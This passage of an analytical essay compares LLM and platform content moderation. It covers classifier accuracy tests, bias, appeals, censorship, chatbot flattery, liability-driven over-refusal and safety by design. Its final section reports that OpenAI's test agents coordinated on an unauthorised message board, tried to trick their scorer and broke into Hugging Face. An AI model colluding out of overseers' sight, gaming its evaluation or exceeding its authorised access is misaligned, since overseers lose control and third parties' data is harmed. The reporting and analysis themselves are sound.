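That conclusion is reasonable for Grok in January. Users hardly disguised their requests, and even a filter that missed a third of them would have stopped thousands of images an hour at the rate Bloomberg reported. Willner wrote that xAI, Grok's developer, did essentially nothing until others forced it to act, and then blocked the requests only where the law required.

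The claim goes too far if it is applied to platforms in general. Testing a classifier on the examples used to build it can't show how many legitimate photo edits it would block, and people who had no reason to hide their requests in January would start trying to hide them once a filter was in place. A platform could install such a filter in good faith and still miss many requests a month later.

### What independent tests found

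Majumdar and colleagues compared LLMs with Bluesky's own moderation system, which combines automatic tools with human moderators. They labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts themselves, including 1,000 chosen at random, and judged 2.7% of the random posts unsafe. On the random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 60% when it received the full policy, while Bluesky's system scored 22%.

Gemini caught about two-thirds of the violations, while Bluesky's system caught 12%. But only 55% of the posts that Gemini flagged were violations. In a thousand posts, Gemini would catch about 18 violations and flag about 15 harmless posts. That error rate would be acceptable for choosing posts for people to review, but not for removing posts automatically. These figures are uncertain because the random sample contained only 27 violations. None of the models flagged any of 1,000 posts from established organisations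 such as news outlets and universities.

The researchers also tried giving the models examples of past decisions instead of written rules. Gemini was almost as accurate this way, at 59%, but took about three times as long and cost about three times as much.

LLMs have particular trouble with posts that quote hateful language in order to oppose it. *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025) reports that a team including Kristina Gligoric of Johns Hopkins University found that LLMs confuse such posts with the speech they oppose in at least 15–20% of cases. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced these errors substantially, which supports one of Willner and Chakrabarti's tips. It is also a reason to test CoPE, which doesn't reason before answering, on such posts.

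Conversations with chatbots are closer to what an AI developer's filter has to judge. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 AI-written conversations, each paired with policies of about 20 rules. A model had to name every rule that the conversation broke and no others. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, did so in 54% of cases when each rule stood alone. When the policy added exceptions and conditions that changed how other rules applied, it succeeded in 35%, and when the policy also used invented concepts, so that the model could not rely on familiar ideas of harm, in 13%.

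A filter that only decides whether to block an answer would make fewer mistakes, because it can miss one broken rule and still block the answer for breaking another. But real policies are full of exceptions, and companies often want to know which rule a user broke before they warn or suspend anyone. Writing clearer exceptions, as Willner and Chakrabarti advise, probably helps, but the best models still can't be relied on to apply them.

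### Bias, appeals and censorship

Willner accepts that models will be biased, but he argues that their biases stay the same long enough for engineers to study and correct them, whereas human moderators' biases change whenever the staff changes. Marlena Wisniak of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who once worked on content governance at Twitter, sees a danger in many platforms sharing the same biases. *Considering the Human Rights Impacts of LLM Content Moderation* (Hendrix, 2025) is an interview with her about her report on the subject. Only a few companies build the largest models, and many platforms adapt those models for moderation. If Meta's Llama model classified pro-Palestinian posts as terrorist content, every platform that built on Llama would do the same unless it noticed and corrected the problem.

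Wisniak also expects models to handle protests and crises badly, because these are unusual events with few examples in training data. She based this prediction partly on reasoning about how models learn and then asking engineers whether it made sense, so it is plausible more than measured. Contradictory Example Training might reduce a base model's biases by forcing it to follow the policy, but Chakrabarti and colleagues say nobody has yet established whether it does.

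Appeals also become harder, because when a post disappears, the user and the platform may not know whether the platform's policy or the underlying model was at fault. Bernard describes research by Matthew Katsaros of Yale Law School and others in which people trusted AI moderators less than human ones, but responded better to AI that explained decisions and helped them understand the rules. Wisniak sees more promise in using LLMs to help people reword posts or file appeals than in automatic removal, which she considers too risky for now.

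Censors can use the same tools. Willner said so at Harvard, describing the technology as a way of sorting things into piles, whatever the piles are for. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite a Freedom House finding that laws in at least 21 countries require or encourage platforms to use machine learning to remove disfavoured political, social or religious speech. They released CoPE under a licence that restricts its use and suggested that such licences should prohibit mass surveillance, but acknowledged that enforcement would be difficult. Five months later, Zentropi released the text version of CoPE's successor under the much more permissive Apache 2.0 licence, with a model card that only discourages surveillance.

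Willner thinks AI will eliminate many outsourced moderation jobs and create others overseeing the systems. Roth expects staff to move from moderating content to auditing automated decisions. Auditors would have to examine posts the model passed as well as posts it removed, because users appeal removals but seldom report everything the model missed. An auditor would have to read about a hundred passed posts to find one missed violation, at the rates Majumdar and colleagues found for Gemini.

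## What does not carry over, and what platforms got wrong

Better classifiers help a platform apply its rules, but some harm doesn't break any rule. Ravi Iyer came to this view while working at Meta, and he explained why in *AI Safety Meet Trust & Safety with Ravi Iyer and David Sullivan* (Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer, 2025), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare.

### What Meta's figures missed

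When Iyer began working on moderation around 2017, his team counted how often people reported bullying and how often they saw posts that Meta later removed as hate speech. Meta got both numbers fairly low. But people outside the company kept describing harms that these numbers didn't measure, and platforms responded by widening their definitions.

Iyer thinks no definition could have been wide enough. He says one of the most common ways to stir up hatred of a group is to publicise a real crime by one of its members. Every group includes some criminals, so there are always true stories to use. Someone who sees 40 such stories about the same minority in a month may well come to fear that minority, yet a reviewer checking the posts one at a time would be right to approve them all.

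Bullying is also hard to recognise from a single message. "Nice sweater" can be a compliment or the latest in a series of insults, and only someone who knows the history can tell which. Iyer therefore prefers to ask users whether anyone has bullied them. Regulators in Australia and Britain run such surveys, which can show that children on one platform receive twice as much unwanted sexual content as children on another.

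Surveys have weaknesses too. Results can be hard to compare between platforms if their users differ in age, and a company can't learn from a high number what to change. Iyer gave no figures for Meta, so it's unclear how far Meta's measurements differed from what users experienced.

His remedies are mostly product changes, such as limits on how many people a new account can contact, accounts that are private by default, and more careful friend suggestions. If a platform expects to moderate a class of content badly, it can stop recommending that content. These changes also affect innocent people. A contact limit, for example, will slow down a new user who is organising a tenants' group.

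Iyer expects AI to make moderation more consistent, and classifiers such as CoPE might do that. He doesn't expect AI to remove bias, because someone still has to decide what content to allow, and people will disagree about that.

### AI companions

Iyer sees a similar problem in chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. Social networks recommended strangers and provocative posts because these kept people on the site, and he thinks chatbots flatter people for the same reason. When a friend of his asked a chatbot for some spreadsheet formulas, it told him that was a great question. To create closeness in a laboratory, psychologists tell people they like them and share personal stories, and chatbots have learned to do both. As with the remark about the sweater, a filter would not flag any single sentence.

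Kevin Frazier, the podcast's host, pointed out that companionship and emotional support made up only 1.9% of ChatGPT's uses. Iyer replied that 1.9% of 700 million people is still a lot. He was right that a small share can matter, but Frazier's figure was a share of uses, so it doesn't show how many people use ChatGPT this way. Many more than 1.9% of users may occasionally confide in a chatbot they mostly use for work.

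Iyer advised OpenAI to drop the assumption that more use means more value, which he called "the original sin of social media". A chatbot should help people do what they came to do and then let them leave. This test works well when someone wants a spreadsheet formula, but it gives less guidance when a lonely adult comes for company, because keeping the conversation going may be what that person asked for. Iyer treats children separately and thinks there is already enough evidence to set limits for them.

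David Sullivan, who runs the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, an industry body, shares Iyer's worry about companies' incentives but is more cautious about legislation. Laws on social media usually cover services where users share things with each other, and some treat search engines separately. AI companions fall between the two. Sullivan doubted that the Kids Online Safety Act, a US bill that many campaigners favoured, would have dealt with chatbots even if Congress had passed it a year or two earlier. He also worried that companies would satisfy a fixed list of requirements, such as removing endless scrolling, and consider the problem solved.

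Sullivan and Iyer disagreed about where to intervene. Sullivan called the constant talk about models a distraction from the products people use. Iyer answered that fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, can hide a dangerous ability without removing it, so he would rather act earlier.

Whether it is better to address a harm in the product or in the model probably depends on the harm. A company can stop an app from sending users pleas to come back without changing the model. But if a model learned to flatter people because raters preferred flattering answers, it will tend to do so in every product built on it.

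Sullivan, speaking from outside the companies, also thought AI companies were dividing up safety work badly. He said one team worries about catastrophic risks, another about bias and accountability, and a third handles trust and safety, and that they don't talk to each other enough.

### From "keep or remove" to "what should it say?"

Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team, also argues that platforms relied too much on rules. It describes working on that team as facing 15 years of moderation disputes all at once. It argues that the industry spent those years asking whether a post should stay up, when it should have asked what people wanted to see.

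The essay divides a platform into four layers: posts, ranking, recommendations and advertising. Moderators apply stricter standards where the company has more say in what people see, so a post that is acceptable on its author's own page may be unsuitable for recommending to a million strangers. A chatbot has no such layers, because the model produces the content, orders it and suggests what to discuss next in a single response.

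Developers also lose some of the evidence that platforms rely on. People evaded Facebook's text classifiers by misspelling slurs or putting words inside images, so moderators turned to behaviour. A misinformation classifier might measure how fast, and in what pattern, accounts were resharing a post, and barely look at what it said. Nobody reshares a private chatbot conversation while it is happening, so developers depend much more on the text, though they can still look for suspicious patterns across accounts.

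As a result, developers have to ask what the model should say, which the author welcomes. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they want to stop taking their antidepressants. There is no post to remove, and refusing to answer may leave the person to stop suddenly and alone. A good answer, which a list of forbidden subjects would not produce, would explain the risks of stopping abruptly and encourage the person to talk to whoever prescribed the drug.

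Robbie Goldfarb, a co-founder of Forum AI, proposes judging answers by whether they fall within a "window of reason", the range of responses that qualified experts would consider reasonable in the circumstances. Goldfarb would have developers put most of their effort into training models to give such answers. Checks on the user's request would mainly supply context, and checks on the response would catch rare failures.

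This doesn't eliminate yes-or-no decisions. The essay acknowledges that filtering requests is "still a binary decision", and a filter on responses must also either let an answer through or stop it. Someone also has to decide whether an answer falls inside the window of reason. The essay exaggerates how simple platforms were, too. Besides keeping or removing a post, a company can leave it up but stop recommending it.

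The essay is more convincing about the limits of refusal. A developer can block every dangerous answer and still have a model that gives poor advice. A moderation team that looks only for violations will not notice the poor advice.

Forum AI has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells evaluations of models' answers. Its *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* explains how it interviews specialists, turns their reasoning into criteria and calibrates LLMs to grade answers as the specialists would. This is still classification, though with criteria more detailed than "allowed" and "forbidden".

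The essay also says the evaluators have no stake in the outcome. According to Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025), Forum AI pays some of its experts and has given others equity. This gives them a reason to want AI companies to buy evaluations, though not to favour a particular model. Forum AI says in a statement of its purpose that its experts also write original material to fill gaps they find in models' answers, so the company may end up judging models that have used its own work.

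### Published policies and legal liability

Paolo Carozza and Suzanne Nossel, members of Meta's Oversight Board, want AI developers to write more rules. In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (Carozza and Nossel, 2025), they called the content policies of LLMs "paper-thin". In December 2025, Meta's published policy for using its AI was just over three pages long, while its community standards for social media were about 80 pages. OpenAI's guidelines were just over 1,000 words.

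The comparison leaves out much of AI model policy, including OpenAI's Model Spec and Meta's leaked internal rules for its chatbots. The page counts are therefore evidence that some developers told users little about what they were allowed to do, but not that the companies had few rules. Carozza and Nossel's stronger point is that a short ban on "impersonation" or "disinformation" doesn't settle the hard cases.

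They also want users to be able to object to answers they consider false or harmful, get a reply and, in severe cases, reach a human. This is harder to provide than an appeal on Facebook, where the platform can restore a post it wrongly removed. A developer that accepts a complaint about a false statement has to stop the model from repeating it to other people in different wording, which may require a filter, a correction to the sources the model searches or further training.

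Carozza and Nossel also expect AI developers to have less legal protection than platforms. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. It covers information provided by someone else, but a chatbot generates its own text. Carozza and Nossel wrote in December 2025 that legal experts largely agreed LLMs would not have similar protection.

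The courts have decided less than that agreement might suggest. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son became intensely attached to one of its chatbots and killed himself. The judge was deciding whether the case could continue, and she declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. Forum AI's essay describes her decision too broadly, as a ruling that the output was a product and not protected speech. The case settled in early 2026, so no higher court reviewed the question.

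If developers are liable for their models' output, they have a stronger reason than platforms had to prevent harm. They also have a reason to refuse anything risky, because the relatives of someone who dies after bad advice may sue, while a nurse who can't get an answer about a dose will probably look elsewhere. Liability could therefore reduce harmful answers but increase refusals of legitimate questions.

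Carozza and Nossel praise Meta for accepting outside oversight, which they help provide as members of its Oversight Board. The Board's *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* also calls for independent oversight, whether people or AI do the moderating. Sullivan values the Board's use of human rights law but thinks years of attention to Facebook have distracted people from services with different problems.

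### Safety by design in practice

Antonina Vykhrest, who worked on safety at TikTok and was a director of trust and safety at Rockstar Games, believes much of what platforms learned applies to AI. The five lessons in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (Vykhrest, 2025) are that AI companies should put social and cultural experts on their safety teams, build safety in from the start, disclose failures, prepare for harms nobody predicted and involve the people most likely to be harmed.

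Few people would dispute any of these, and a company can easily say it has followed them. Vykhrest also concedes that AI differs from social media in important ways. AI systems can make decisions and act, and some might pursue goals in ways people can't control. Often one company develops a model and others build products on it. This complicates her advice to build safety in from the start, because the company that knows the users may not be able to change the model.

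Child safety shows how companies deal with this. In 2024, Google, OpenAI and the image-generation company Invoke were among the companies committed to nine principles for preventing child sexual abuse with generative AI. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology, and the group All Tech Is Human organised the effort. Staff from Google and Invoke described their progress at TrustCon that July, in Thorn's *Enacting Generative AI Safety by Design Principles to Combat Child Sexual Abuse* (2024).

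Removing child sexual abuse images from training data is necessary but may not be enough, because a model can learn what children look like from innocent photographs and what sex looks like from pictures of adults, and then combine them. Devon Hopkins of Invoke said that open-source developers were considering leaving children out of the data. This would make abuse images much harder to produce, and it would not depend on a filter recognising each request. It would also prevent an illustrator from using the model to draw a child for a picture book.

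Callegari uses the term more loosely in *Why trust and safety discussions are key to AI safety*, giving the example of an AI system that declines a request because it could affect children. But a refusal depends on the system recognising a bad request, so it's closer to ordinary enforcement than to a model that lacks the ability to comply.

Invoke doesn't control every model its customers use, and some people have built models specifically to make abuse images. The company keeps digital fingerprints of the known abuse models. If a user tries to load one of these models, Invoke blocks it and directs the user to a self-help programme. Like PhotoDNA, this method can only detect what has already been fingerprinted.

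Companies that host models had already faced similar decisions. *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here* (Gahntz, 2023) describes how Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, blocked downloads of a model trained on posts from the message board 4chan. Some Hugging Face users called that censorship.

Google works on a much larger scale. Emily Cashman Kirstein, who led its child safety policy, said the company kept all its child-safety requirements for generative AI on one internal page and built them into the product approval process. Teams had to include checks on inputs and outputs, and users could report anything that got through. Hopkins warned that people will agree with a safety goal in meetings and then drop it when they plan the next round of work, unless it is a formal company target. None of the panellists said how much abuse their measures had prevented.

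At TrustCon 2026, the speakers from Character.AI and k-ID also said that principles were not enough. k-ID wrote in its summary of the session that a safety policy is "just a PDF" if the product behaves the same whatever the user's age or location. The speakers proposed software that adjusts the product while someone is using it, so that a 13-year-old and an adult could send the same message and be treated differently.

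Such a system has to get people's ages right, and k-ID sells products for that purpose. The speakers also claimed that good design for different ages would increase engagement and the value of each customer. The summary gives no figures to support this claim, which is hard to reconcile with Iyer's advice. A company that counts longer conversations as evidence that its safety measures work may reward the chatbot for the flattery that worried him.

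### Agents and the Hugging Face break-in

Vykhrest's point that AI systems now act applies especially to agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face hack* (2026) dates the break-in to 9 July. Hugging Face disclosed it a week later, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July.

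In August, the evaluation group METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and found that the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt reports in a summary of the same title (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

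Content rules offered little protection here. No malicious user had asked for the break-in. *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the models were running with "reduced cyber refusals", since a model that refuses to hack can't show how well it hacks. Many steps in an attack, such as reading a file or sending a message, also look like ordinary work when a reviewer sees them separately, just as one true crime story looks like ordinary news. A platform can still remove a harmful post that it missed, but it can't take back data an intruder has already seen.

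Orr prefers to deal with risks before release, which makes sense for a chatbot that harms people once they start using it. But these agents did their damage before release, while the main model in the attack was still internal to OpenAI.

Platform experience was more relevant to detecting the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to software that looks for unusual activity and connects separate warning signs. The company then used LLMs to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Teams that hunt for networks of fake accounts also look for connections between actions that seem harmless alone. Forum AI's point about missing signals applies to private chats, but hundreds of agents working together leave patterns that investigators can find.

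Iyer's preference for design over judgement also suits agents. A developer can restrict which computers an agent can reach without working out what it intends. But computer security specialists have imposed such limits for decades, so they can teach AI developers more about them than moderators can. The investigation's agreed scope did not include how well OpenAI's own safeguards worked.

Hugging Face's response then ran into a familiar moderation problem, a false positive with serious consequences. The kind of guardrail that OpenAI had loosened for its test hindered the company's investigation, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. Defenders have to show a model the attacker's commands to ask what those commands did, and a filter can wrongly flag that as an attack.
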